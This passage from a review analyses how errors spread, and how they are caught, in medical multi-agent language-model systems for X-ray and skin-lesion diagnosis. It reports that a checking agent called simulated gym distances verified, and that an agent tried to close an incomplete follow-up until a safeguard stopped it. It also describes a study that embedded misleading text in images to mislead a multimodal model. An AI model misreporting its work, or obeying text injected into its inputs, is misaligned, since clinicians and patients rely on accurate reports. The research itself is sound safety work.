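These experiments mostly measure how one model responds to an error. Predicting the effect on the final report also requires following the error through the rest of the system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*.

They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and keep everything else the same. A language model then compares the two versions of each agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations, departures from the source material and irrelevance. For each agent, REPA relates these scores by two equations:

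*x*ᵢₙ = *A f* + *ε*ᵢₙ

*x*ₒᵤₜ = *M x*ᵢₙ + *ε*ₒᵤₜ

Here *f* lists the differences in everything the agent receives, including the outputs of earlier agents. *A* describes how those differences combine into a difference in the agent's whole input, *x*ᵢₙ, and *M* describes how strongly the agent passes that difference on to its output, *x*ₒᵤₜ. The *ε* terms are what the equations do not explain. Because there are four kinds of error, *A* and *M* are matrices (grids of numbers), so one kind can lead to another, as when an incoming factual mistake reappears as a hallucination.

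Yu and colleagues estimate *A* and *M* for each agent on one set of questions. For a new question, they measure the planted error where it enters, then predict each agent's output in order and use it to predict the next agent's input.

The five-agent X-ray pipeline can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose there is only one kind of error, and a retrieval mistake changes the five old reports by 0.8.

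- The draft agent passes on 75% of the difference in its input, so the draft changes by 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60.
- The refiner gives equal weight to the old reports and the draft, so its input changes by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. It passes on 60% of this, and the key findings change by 0.42.
- The synthesis agent gives a weight of 0.5 each to the draft and the key findings, so its input changes by 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.51. The caption is the same in both runs and adds nothing. The agent passes on 80%, and the final report changes by about 0.41.

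The draft contributes 0.24 of that 0.41, and the key findings contribute 0.17. Even a refiner that removed all the error from the key findings would leave the 0.24 that comes through the draft. The chain formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that every error must pass through every agent.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six ways of arranging agents, including a sequence, a debate and a vote. The main task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared REPA with direct regression, which uses the planted error to predict the change in the final answer without modelling the agents in between. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 when the method puts the test conditions in the right order of vulnerability. REPA averaged 0.84 and direct regression 0.47.

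REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of each change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. On a wider set of ten subjects, its average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA is therefore more useful for identifying which arrangement is most vulnerable than for estimating how many answers will be wrong. In addition, the scores measure how much a text changes, and a large change in the text may not change the answer.

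The language model that scored the differences also received details of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat them as evidence. These details might have made the scores more regular and easier to predict. However, Yu and colleagues evaluated both methods on the same scores, so this weakness is less likely to explain REPA's large lead in ranking.

The experiments also show that a system can often reach the right answer despite an error. When Yu and colleagues planted a factual error in one agent's input, average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with 16 to 27 when the error was in the agents' shared input. If every error at a single agent had made the final answer wrong, as the 77% calculation assumes, accuracy would have fallen almost to zero. But these were general knowledge questions, and REPA was not tested on medical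 tasks. The agents could often draw on other evidence, whereas the text-only agents in the X-ray pipeline have only one caption.

### EviAgent without its classifier

Qi and colleagues report a possible case of error propagation in chest X-ray reporting. When they removed the disease classifier from EviAgent, the system's Semb score on MIMIC-CXR fell from 43.6 to 23.1, below the 26.1 that Qwen3-VL-8B scored without tools.

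In Qi and colleagues' account of error propagation, the planner starts from a false guess about the patient's condition, which misdirects the tools it uses next. The design makes this plausible, because a planner that wrongly guesses effusion will retrieve old reports from the effusion collection, and these could appear to confirm the guess.

Tools that look for a named structure can have a similar effect. *Meissa* (2026) describes a case from another medical system, in which a model had to decide whether a pathology image showed a particular tumour. The model asked a segmentation tool to mark gastrointestinal tissue. The tool outlined a large area, as it often does whether or not the requested structure is there, and the model wrongly concluded that the tumour was present. If EviAgent's box-drawing tool also tends to mark whatever the planner asks for, it would reinforce the planner's false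 guesses.

However, most of EviAgent's loss has a simpler explanation. Removing the classifier took away the list of diseases that had probably raised the Semb score. This alone could return the system to the level of the unaided model, which would account for 17.5 of the 20.5 points lost and leave only 3 to explain another way.

Either propagation or omission could account for those 3 points. EviAgent writes its report from the evidence it has extracted. Without the classifier, it might leave out a finding that Qwen3-VL-8B, working alone, would have noticed in the image and reported. That would lower the score even if no false guess had spread.

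The other results are mixed. Without the classifier, EviAgent scored slightly above the unaided model on RadCliQ (65.1 against 64.2) and on RaTE, which compares medical terms (50.6 against 48.9). Its Semb score was again below the unaided model's on IU X-ray (43.1 against 46.5), but the two scores were almost equal on CheXpert Plus. So the evidence for propagation consists of small differences in one score on two of the three datasets. A direct test would add a false disease to the classifier's list and measure how often it carried over into the later tools' output and the final report.

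### How far errors travel in failed runs

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen when an error occurs where researchers put it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that arose naturally. They analysed the complete logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from the Who&When dataset of general tasks, and none was an imaging task. For each run, they identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure and followed it to the point where the failure became visible.

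The median error path had five hops, or recorded points where the system reused the mistaken information. In the Who&When runs, the median error began 18% of the way through the run. Errors often began as a poor decision or an invented fact that entered the plan or the list of known facts. In 37 of the 88 runs, the error began before the step that Who&When's human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because that later step acted on an assumption that was already wrong.

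In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported those gyms as verified.

These agents may catch more errors than the figures suggest, because the sample contains only failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed and repaired an error would often have succeeded and been left out, so the study can't provide a repair rate. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked a sample of its records by hand. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the one human annotators marked as decisive, which is reasonable given that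 the two definitions differ.

Wang and colleagues also found a fault in the Who&When data that affects earlier research on it. In 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset labels a different agent as at fault in 21 of them. In some published scores for finding the agent at fault in these long logs, a program therefore gets credit for blaming an agent that did not produce the final answer.

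An error in the five-agent X-ray pipeline has a shorter path, with at most three handoffs as it moves from retrieval through the draft and the key findings to the synthesis agent. New mistakes can enter at fewer points, but the agents also have fewer chances to remove earlier ones.

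## Whether later agents catch earlier errors

Designers put a reviewer or synthesis agent near the end of a system hoping it will catch earlier agents' errors. RadCouncil's reviewer did so when it queried an oedema that had no basis in the radiologist's findings. To do this regularly, an agent has to find the error, decide which of two conflicting statements is true and rewrite the text without adding a new mistake. The extra stage helps only if the agent repairs more reports than it spoils. The most detailed tests use medical questions with fixed answers so that researchers can tell at every stage whether an agent was right.

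### An audit of six systems

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, recorded what agents did between reading a case and settling on an answer. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covers six published systems and six datasets. Three datasets contain only text, and the other three pair each question with a medical image, such as a pathology slide, an X-ray or a CT scan. Each system answered 100 questions from each dataset with each of four language models, which makes 14,400 cases (6 × 6 × 4 × 100). Every agent in a system ran on the same model, and the baseline was a single copy of that model answering the same questions.

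Five of the six systems are mostly panels. In MedAgents, for example, several specialists analyse the case separately, another agent merges their opinions into a report, and the specialists review it until they agree or run out of rounds. The sixth, HealthcareAgent, is closer to a pipeline with a checking stage. It makes a preliminary analysis, has reviewers look for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors, and then passes everything to a final agent.

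Discussion made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over the 24 combinations of dataset and model, the single model answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, and the five panels answered between 73.3% and 74.3% correctly. HealthcareAgent, the one system with dedicated reviewers, averaged 70.2% and scored below the single model in 18 of the 24 comparisons. But its designers built it for medical consultations, where warnings about emergencies are useful, and such warnings don't count towards the score on a multiple-choice test.

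To find out what went wrong in the discussions, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the mistakes in 720 logs, and two clinical experts sorted the labels into ten kinds of failure. Gemini-3-Flash then checked all 14,400 cases for these failures as they ran, without affecting them.

They checked this automated auditor on 20 flagged and 20 unflagged examples of each failure, and three medical experts judged each example. The auditor's average F1 was 0.845. It missed only 6 failures but raised 48 false alarms, so about a quarter of its 200 flags were wrong. It was less reliable on unsupported observations, with an F1 of 0.743, which works out to 13 correct flags out of 20 and 2 missed failures among the unflagged examples. False alarms and missed failures partly cancel out in an overall rate, but the rates are still estimates.

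#### How a false observation spreads

The auditor found an unsupported observation in 16.63% of cases, and in 36.14% of cases from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. These observations usually appeared when an agent first read the case and often remained in later rounds.

In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer, A, but misdescribed the image. It mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation in progress. The other agents adopted and elaborated on this description, and all the agents eventually voted for B, which was wrong. Scoring the first agent's answer would not have revealed the problem, because that answer was still correct when the agent introduced the false description.

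Later agents could have corrected the description by looking at the image again, but they seldom went back to the evidence. In 98.42% of cases, the auditor found at least one point where an agent repeated earlier views without adding anything new. This figure is high partly because agents that are all correct from the start have little to add, and because Zhu and colleagues count a case even if the repetition happens only once. Still, it suggests that when a second agent agrees, it usually hasn't re-examined the image.

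Some panels also lacked the relevant expertise. When the systems chose their own specialists, the choice didn't suit the task in 22.71% of all cases and 78.69% of cases with pathology images. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. Since every specialist is the same model with a different prompt, it's unclear how much a better choice would have helped.

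#### Who the synthesis agent believes

The synthesis agent, which combines the opinions, often relied on who had given them. Zhu and colleagues call this authority bias and count it when the agent accepts a claim based on the speaker's role alone, without checking the case. It occurred in 28.76% of cases. In one, about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialists stood by answer A, but the synthesis agent chose B because the agent with the radiology role preferred it. That role is only an instruction in a prompt, so deferring to it is less sensible than trusting a radiologist over an internist about a scan in a hospital.

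Authority bias became more common with each round, and so did the tendency to overlook contradictions between agents:

| Failure | First synthesis | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority bias | 35.30% | 63.23% | 68.75% |
| Overlooked contradiction | 3.39% | 53.23% | 69.79% |

Selection could explain why the table seems to show agents becoming more deferential as they talk. These systems hold another round only if the agents have failed to agree. In the three systems that can repeat the process, only 545 of 7,185 cases had successive rounds to compare. Those cases are probably harder and contain more disagreement, so agents have more contradictions to overlook and more occasions to defer to a title. To separate selection from a real change in deference, Zhu and colleagues would have to follow the same cases from round to round or force easy cases through extra rounds.

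Authority bias also varied widely with the underlying model. On image questions, the auditor found it in 22.6% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 64.4% with GLM-4.6V, an open-weight model.

The audit counts these failures whether or not the final answer was wrong, so its rates don't measure how many diagnoses went wrong because of the discussions. The agents do sometimes review properly. In a question about placing breathing tubes in patients aboard a helicopter, a reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus, and the discussion changed direction.

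### Unsupported claims in the explanation

A system can choose the right answer for false reasons, and scoring only the answer doesn't detect them. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) therefore scored explanations as well as answers in a text-only experiment. Errors in explanations matter for X-ray reporting because a report consists mostly of similar statements.

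They compared a single model with three arrangements of agents, all running on the same model:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- In the debate, three agents read one another's answers over two rounds, and a final agent combines the results.
- In the hierarchy, three agents write answers, three more revise them, and a final agent combines the revisions.

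The final agent always receives the original question and any accompanying patient record, so it can check the other texts against them.

Jang and colleagues tested four models on three tasks, with 200 items each: answering exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in a discharge summary. A language model split each explanation into single claims and checked them. On the exam questions, a claim counted as a hallucination if the reference texts did not support it. On the other tasks, it counted if it contradicted the patient's record or another claim in the same explanation.

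Three arrangements, four models and three tasks gave 36 comparisons with a single model. In 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the change in hallucination excluded zero. Chance would produce about two such results, so some of these effects are probably real. Four were decreases, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, spread over the other three models. The answers improved in 23 of the 36 comparisons, so a designer who measured only the answers would often have recorded an improvement while the explanations became less reliable.

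The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were arranged. On the exam questions, 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims were hallucinations when it worked alone, and the panel reduced this to 13.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, the rate was 29.7% alone and 35.1% after a debate. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference.

#### Can the model revise its own text?

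Jang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between models. In every arrangement, a model has to revise text written by copies of itself. If it is bad at revising, it has more chances to make the text worse when there are more rounds.

In one test, each model received its own explanations with the false claims marked and was asked to rewrite them. GPT-5.4-mini's share of claims refuted by the exam references fell from 4.2% to 2.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced its errors by 16% to 31%, depending on the kind of error. Qwen3-32B reduced only the refuted claims, by 19%. Llama-3.2-3B made no measurable improvement on any kind of error, and it introduced new contradictions about twice as often as the other models.

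The order roughly matches how collaboration affected each model. GPT-5.4-mini gained most from both corrections and collaboration, while Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from corrections and deteriorated most when collaborating. Four models are too few to establish a cause, and DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern well. It could act on corrections, but on the exam questions the panel raised its share of claims that no reference could confirm or refute from 14.7% to 17.4%. One possible reason is that the models in the correction experiment were told where their errors were, whereas a reviewer in a real system has to find them first. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were worse at finding errors than at repairing them.

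A strong final agent can remove a large share of earlier errors. In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the texts that Llama-3.2-3B had written in the hierarchy and replaced only the last agent with GPT-5.4-mini. Refuted claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4% on the exam questions, and contradictions of the record fell from 36.3% to 12.5% on the discharge summaries.

The same may not hold for the five-agent X-ray pipeline, for two reasons. GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.2% on the exam questions by itself, so it may have written its own answer and ignored the weaker drafts. That would remove the errors but make the earlier agents pointless. GPT-5.4-mini also had the source material, whereas the synthesis agent in the X-ray pipeline doesn't receive the image.

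### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Discussion might reveal which answers are doubtful even if it doesn't correct errors. A hospital could accept the cases on which all agents agree and send the rest to a doctor. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested whether agreement is still a useful guide to which cases need a doctor once the agents have consulted one another.

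Nguyen and colleagues ran a simplified version of MedAgents with three open-weight models on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 from a Vietnamese collection. In this version, three agents with different specialist roles analyse a question and vote. A coordinator summarises their analyses in three to five sentences. Each agent reads the summary and votes again, and a last step turns the revised positions into one answer. Nguyen and colleagues kept the votes from before and after the consultation.

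#### Measuring a warning signal

To measure how well agreement separates wrong answers from right ones, they used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick one question that the system got wrong and one that it got right, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the agents agreed less on the wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

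AUROC = P(less agreement on the wrong answer) + ½ × P(equal agreement)

Nguyen and colleagues multiply this by 100, so a perfect signal scores 100 and a useless one scores 50.

Suppose three agents are unanimous on 90% of the questions they get right and 50% of those they get wrong, and split two to one on the rest. If one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the probability that the agents agree less on the wrong one is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The probability of a tie is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.50. A tie counts as half in the AUROC, which is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, or 70 on the scale of 100.

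Now suppose that a discussion makes the agents unanimous on 97% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The probability that they agree less on the wrong answer falls to 0.1 × 0.97, or 0.097, and that of a tie rises to 0.876, so the AUROC is only about 54. The agents agree more often, but a doctor can now learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether an answer is right. These percentages are invented, but they are close to the results for one of the models, Qwen3-32B, on the American exam.

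#### Why the signal disappears

The same thing happened with every model and both sets of questions. The table gives the ranges:

| Measure | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 41–90% | 65–97% |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 64–94% | 54–92% |
| Unanimous but wrong, as a share of all questions | 5–19% | 8–30% |
| AUROC of agreement | 62–69 | 54–57 |

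The accuracy of the final answers was always within 1.2 percentage points of that of a simple majority of the first votes. After a two-to-one vote, the lone agent switched to the majority's answer nearly as often when it had been right (59% to 72% of cases) as when it had been wrong (63% to 78%).

Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to check that this was enough to destroy the signal. They took the recorded votes and, for questions with a two-to-one split, varied the rule for when the lone agent switched. When lone agents switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was between 54 and 57, as in the real consultations. When only the wrong ones switched, it stayed between 61 and 68, even though the agents ended up unanimous about as often. Convergence is therefore harmless if the agents that switch are the ones that were wrong.

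In MedAgentAudit, Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong majority suppressed a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. That rate is low partly because most cases contain no correct minority to suppress. Nguyen and colleagues looked only at questions where exactly one agent was right at first, and found that the final answer was wrong 65% to 78% of the time.

Two changes to the design made little difference. On the Vietnamese questions, a panel of three different models started with more reliable agreement, but its AUROC still fell from 68 to 57. Most of the new agreement came from the smallest model switching to the other two models' answers. When the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a summary, AUROC fell from 63 to 55.

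The study used multiple-choice questions, open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and only one round of consultation. A stronger model might defend a correct minority view better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest telling agents to keep their answer unless they can identify a specific error in it, but they haven't tested this.

#### Recording the votes first

The votes cast before the consultation contain the useful information, so the simplest remedy is to save them. On the American exam, Qwen3-32B's final answers were wrong 16.7% of the time. If the system kept the 80% of questions with the strongest agreement after the consultation and sent the rest to a doctor, 15.5% of the answers it kept would still be wrong. Using the earlier votes to choose which 80% of the same final answers to keep would reduce this to 10.2%. The system already produces these votes, so it only needs to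 record them.

A system could also skip the discussion whenever the first votes are unanimous. Doing so kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure and reduced model calls per question from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

An equivalent check for X-ray reports would compare the agents' texts finding by finding before the synthesis agent combines them. If the draft mentioned an effusion and the caption described sharp costophrenic angles, a program could flag the conflict for the radiologist, whatever the final report said. The program should count the draft and the key findings as one vote, because they aren't independent.

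Early votes can't reveal a mistake that all the agents share. The agents unanimously chose a wrong answer on 5% to 19% of the questions before any discussion. Relying on a single X-ray is another reason agents may all be wrong.

### Agents whose only job is to check

Panel members have to assess one another's answers while holding opinions of their own. A dedicated verifier might do better, particularly if it can look at the original evidence. CogRad, the X-ray system of Khan and colleagues, includes such an agent, called the Verifier.

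Khan and colleagues retrained CogRad without the verifier's part of the training objective. This lowered the system's score on CIDEr, a word-matching measure that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, from 0.322 to 0.273 on CheXpert Plus and from 0.724 to 0.605 on IU X-ray. The experiment tests how the verifier affects training, but it doesn't isolate the check that takes place after the system has written a draft. CIDEr also measures a report's wording rather than whether its findings are correct.

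With the complete verifier, about 44% of the findings and devices that CogRad mentioned were absent from the radiologist's report, on both datasets. Some of these may be true findings that the radiologist left out. Khan and colleagues don't give the figure without the verifier, so we can't tell how many errors the verifier prevented, if any.

It isn't clear how CogRad's verifier would learn to give a false sentence a low score, because the training objective sets the same high target for agreement with the image for every word of a radiologist's report and includes no false sentences for contrast. When a sentence scores below the threshold, CogRad increases the suspicion scores of all regions of the image by half, up to a maximum of 1, and rewrites the whole report without telling the writing agent which sentence caused the problem. A better test would run the same trained system with and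 without the final check, and count how many false sentences the check removed and how many true ones it lost.

In *Radiologist Copilot*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested their system with and without its checking stage. The system writes the liver section of CT reports, and a language model then checks the format, content and language of each draft and returns unsatisfactory ones with comments. On 367 scans, removing this check lowered the GREEN score from 0.438 to 0.436 and RadGraph F1 from 0.259 to 0.255. By comparison, removing the step that plans which features of the liver to examine lowered GREEN to 0.227.

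Yu and colleagues explain that the controller had little to do because most drafts already met the required standard. But a GREEN score of 0.44 is well below 1, so there was plenty left to correct. More likely, the controller couldn't detect what was wrong. As they describe it, a language model assesses the text of the report, so it could notice a misspelling or an impression that contradicts the findings, but not a reported lesion that isn't on the scan. In a separate demonstration, it found spelling errors and inconsistencies in one report that Yu and colleagues had deliberately made faulty, but the ablation suggests that such errors contributed little to the system's mistakes.

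#### A planted error in thirty cases

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Vibe Medicine*, tried to test error detection directly. In their system, VIBEMed, a diagnostic agent reads the patient's record, including written imaging reports but no images, and a treatment agent plans therapy from the diagnosis. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 complex cases, each with a clinical error that would lead to unsafe treatment if missed. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both agents. Another language model, Qwen3.6 Plus, scored the output on eight criteria worth five points each, including error detection and the prevention of error propagation.

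| System | Mean score out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Model with no agent structure | 35.13 |
| Diagnostic agent only | 36.97 |
| Treatment agent only | 31.53 |
| Both agents | 39.20 |

The two agents together scored highest, and their results varied less from case to case than the plain model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the treatment agent detects and compensates for what the diagnostic agent misses.

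The totals are compatible with the second agent correcting the first, but they don't establish it. Zhang and colleagues don't publish separate scores for error detection, so the gain could come from other criteria, such as completeness or clear reasoning. A diagnostic agent working alone would also lose points on the appropriateness of the treatment. And since the error was in the case itself, the diagnostic agent had the first chance to find it. To show that the second agent corrects the first, they would need to leave the record accurate, insert the error into the diagnosis and count how often the treatment agent noticed.

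#### Checking against the record

A verifier's task is easier when a written record contains the answer. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* tests this in administrative work, where agents complete documents and follow-up requests.

In one episode from *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.3 had to record which findings someone had communicated to the referring doctor in person. The patient had a pulmonary embolism, which nobody had yet communicated in person. The record also contained the previous day's X-ray report, which described a pleural effusion and noted that the radiologist had telephoned the results. The agent's first attempt mixed up the two findings by adding the effusion to the overview. With the safeguard running, the agent removed that statement and filed an urgent request for someone to tell the doctor about the embolism.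 When only the agent's permissions were restricted, it finished the task without filing the request.

In another episode, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice tried to mark the follow-up of a growing lung nodule as complete, although the latest report recommended a biopsy, and the safeguard stopped it. Two selected episodes are not enough to estimate a success rate, but in both the safeguard prevented errors that could have delayed a patient's care.

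## When several components are wrong for the same reason

Suppose one agent misses 10% of the effusions in a set of X-rays, and a second agent, which also misses 10%, checks the same images. If their errors are independent, both agents miss only 1% of the effusions (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same effusions, both miss 10%, and their agreement makes each false negative look confirmed. Errors that several agents make because they share an input or a model are called common-cause errors. Discussion can also lead agents to agree on a wrong answer, but a common cause can do so before they exchange any messages.

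### The same mistake in separate programs

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority result. In their safety calculations, they assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program was right on more than 99% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Some students had made the same mistake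 without conferring. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen. Let *θ* be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on a particular input. For two programs picked at random,

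P(both fail) = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the probability that both agents are wrong if their errors are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that each X-ray agent independently has a 50% chance of being wrong on any of the hardest 20% of images and is never wrong on the rest. Each agent is then wrong on 10% of all images, but two agents are both wrong on 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), not the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all images. On very hard images, voting increases the error rate. If each agent has a 70% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time.

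Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion but don't necessarily eliminate it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 tests on which several failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Combining the programs in threes by majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests.

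### One image, one model or one document

Agents that read X-rays can share an image, a model or both. In the five-agent pipeline of Yi and colleagues, the X-ray influences the final report through a search for similar patients and through a vision agent, and a misleading image can affect both. Suppose a fold of skin blurs the left costophrenic angle in the X-ray of the woman with an enlarged heart. The search might match her with patients who have effusions, and the vision agent might also describe an effusion. The synthesis agent would then receive texts that agree with one another but are all wrong because of the same shadow.

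Copies of one model also share its blind spots. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports a test of five open models on 432 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of them, answering "no" every time, and its fluent explanations named the signs of a collapsed lung but denied that they were present. A simple classifier could detect the pneumothorax from the model's internal activations, so the model had encoded the finding but did not report it. A panel of five Qwen agents would very probably have agreed on the wrong answer, whatever specialist titles their prompts gave them.

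A shared document can also lead quite different models to make the same mistakes. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 169 text questions about radiology, first alone and then with a report compiled from a radiology reference source. Every model received the same report for a given question. With the report, the average share of models with the right answer rose from 74% to 81%. But the most popular answer was wrong on 20 questions, up from 16, because some of the models' remaining errors now coincided. On 11 questions, the report increased agreement on a wrong answer.

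### A dermatology system with two channels

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured how often two parts of a medical image system fail together. The system uses two channels to decide whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows cancer, and a program can compare their answers. The retrieval channel finds the five most similar photographs in a set of 1,609 and takes their majority diagnosis, cancer or not cancer. The reasoning channel is a multimodal language model that looks at the photograph, can call tools and receives the retrieved cases before it answers. Paul and colleagues averaged the results across two such models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B.

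They also compared two ways of preparing the photograph for the search. In the crop-first order, the system cuts out the lesion and searches with that crop. In the full-image order, it searches with the whole photograph, shrunk to the size the image encoder accepts. Both orders use the same models, prompts and reference photographs.

To create an error with a known cause, Paul and colleagues put text pointing to the wrong answer into 344 test images from 206 patients. The retrieval encoder could read the text in a crop, but usually not in a shrunken photograph. The reasoning model often followed the text in both orders.

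| Outcome | Do the answers differ? | Crop first | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels right | No | 23% | 19% |
| Only one channel wrong | Yes | 22% | 46% |
| Both wrong, same answer | No | 55% | 35% |
| Both wrong, different answers | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows follow from the shares reported by Paul and colleagues, who also separate cases where only the retrieval channel was wrong from cases where only the reasoning channel was wrong. With the full image, the most common outcome was an error by the reasoning channel alone (38% of cases).

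The zeros in the last row are unavoidable because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If a lesion is cancer, for example, two wrong channels must both answer "not cancer". A program that looks for disagreement can therefore never detect a case in which both channels are wrong.

#### The ceiling on a disagreement check

This puts a limit on what such a program can achieve. Let *p*₂ be the share of cases in which only the retrieval channel is wrong, *p*₃ the share in which only the reasoning channel is wrong, and *p*₄ₐ the share in which both are wrong and agree. At least one channel is wrong in *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ₐ of all cases. The answers differ in *p*₂ + *p*₃ of them. The largest share of faulty cases that a disagreement check can detect is therefore

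*R*\* = (*p*₂ + *p*₃) / (*p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ₐ)

- With crop-first retrieval, *R*\* = 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.55) = 0.29. Both channels were wrong in the other 71% of faulty cases.
- With full-image retrieval, *R*\* = 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.35) = 0.57. Both channels were wrong in the other 43%.

Changing the order of two processing steps thus halved the share of faulty cases that the check could detect. A developer who chose by accuracy on unaltered images would have slightly preferred crop-first retrieval, even though the check misses more faulty cases with that order. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) was 0.772 with crop-first retrieval and 0.766 with the full image.

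The argument also applies to X-ray reports when a program compares the agents' texts finding by finding. Each finding is then a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there an effusion?", so if the draft and the caption are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The percentages would differ, because they depend on the system and the kind of fault.

#### Shared input and passed-on error

The two channels can be wrong together because both follow the text, or because the retrieval channel finds misleading cases and passes them to the reasoning model. When Paul and colleagues withheld the retrieved cases from the reasoning model, the share of cases with both channels wrong fell from 55% to 38% in the crop-first order and from 35% to 28% in the full-image order. Error propagation could therefore account for nearly a third of the joint failures in the crop-first order. The rest are consistent with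 both channels following the same text, although a net change does not establish the cause of any single failure.

At such high error rates, some joint failures would occur by chance. With the full image, the reasoning channel was wrong in 73% of cases and the retrieval channel in about 43%. Unrelated errors at those rates would coincide in about 32% of cases, close to the 35% Paul and colleagues observed. This is the situation Eckhardt and Lee described. The text makes an image hard for both channels, which is enough to make them fail together with little further connection between them.

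The order also mattered for 309 photographs from a hospital in Argentina. Both channels were wrong in 49% of cases with crop-first retrieval and 31% with the full image.

#### Misleading text compared with blur

Paul and colleagues also ran each language model without the tools. They counted an answer as confidently wrong if it was wrong and the model gave it in at least four of five runs.

| Images | Model alone | Full image | Crop first |
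|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Misleading text | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| Blur or compression | 18% | 19% | 19% |

The text raised the rate of confidently wrong answers by 23 percentage points for the model alone and by 39 points for the crop-first system. The ratio of these increases, called the amplification, is 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.13). For the full-image system it was 1.43, also clearly above 1. The extra components made the system slightly more accurate on ordinary images but more vulnerable to the text. The models' stated confidence was of little use for detecting the errors. In the crop-first system it averaged 86%, although balanced accuracy had fallen to 0.247.

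Blur and compression also caused errors, but Paul and colleagues detected no amplification. The ratio was 1.17 in both orders, and the confidence intervals, from about 0.9 to 1.5, included 1. They attribute this to a blurred image containing no message for the components to follow. In a separate measurement, misleading text moved the encoder's representation of the image towards the meaning of the text, while blur, compression and text with no diagnostic content had no detectable effect of this kind. Most technical faults in X-rays are probably more like blur than misleading text, so the 71% is unlikely to be a typical rate of joint failure.

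#### What the consistency check achieved

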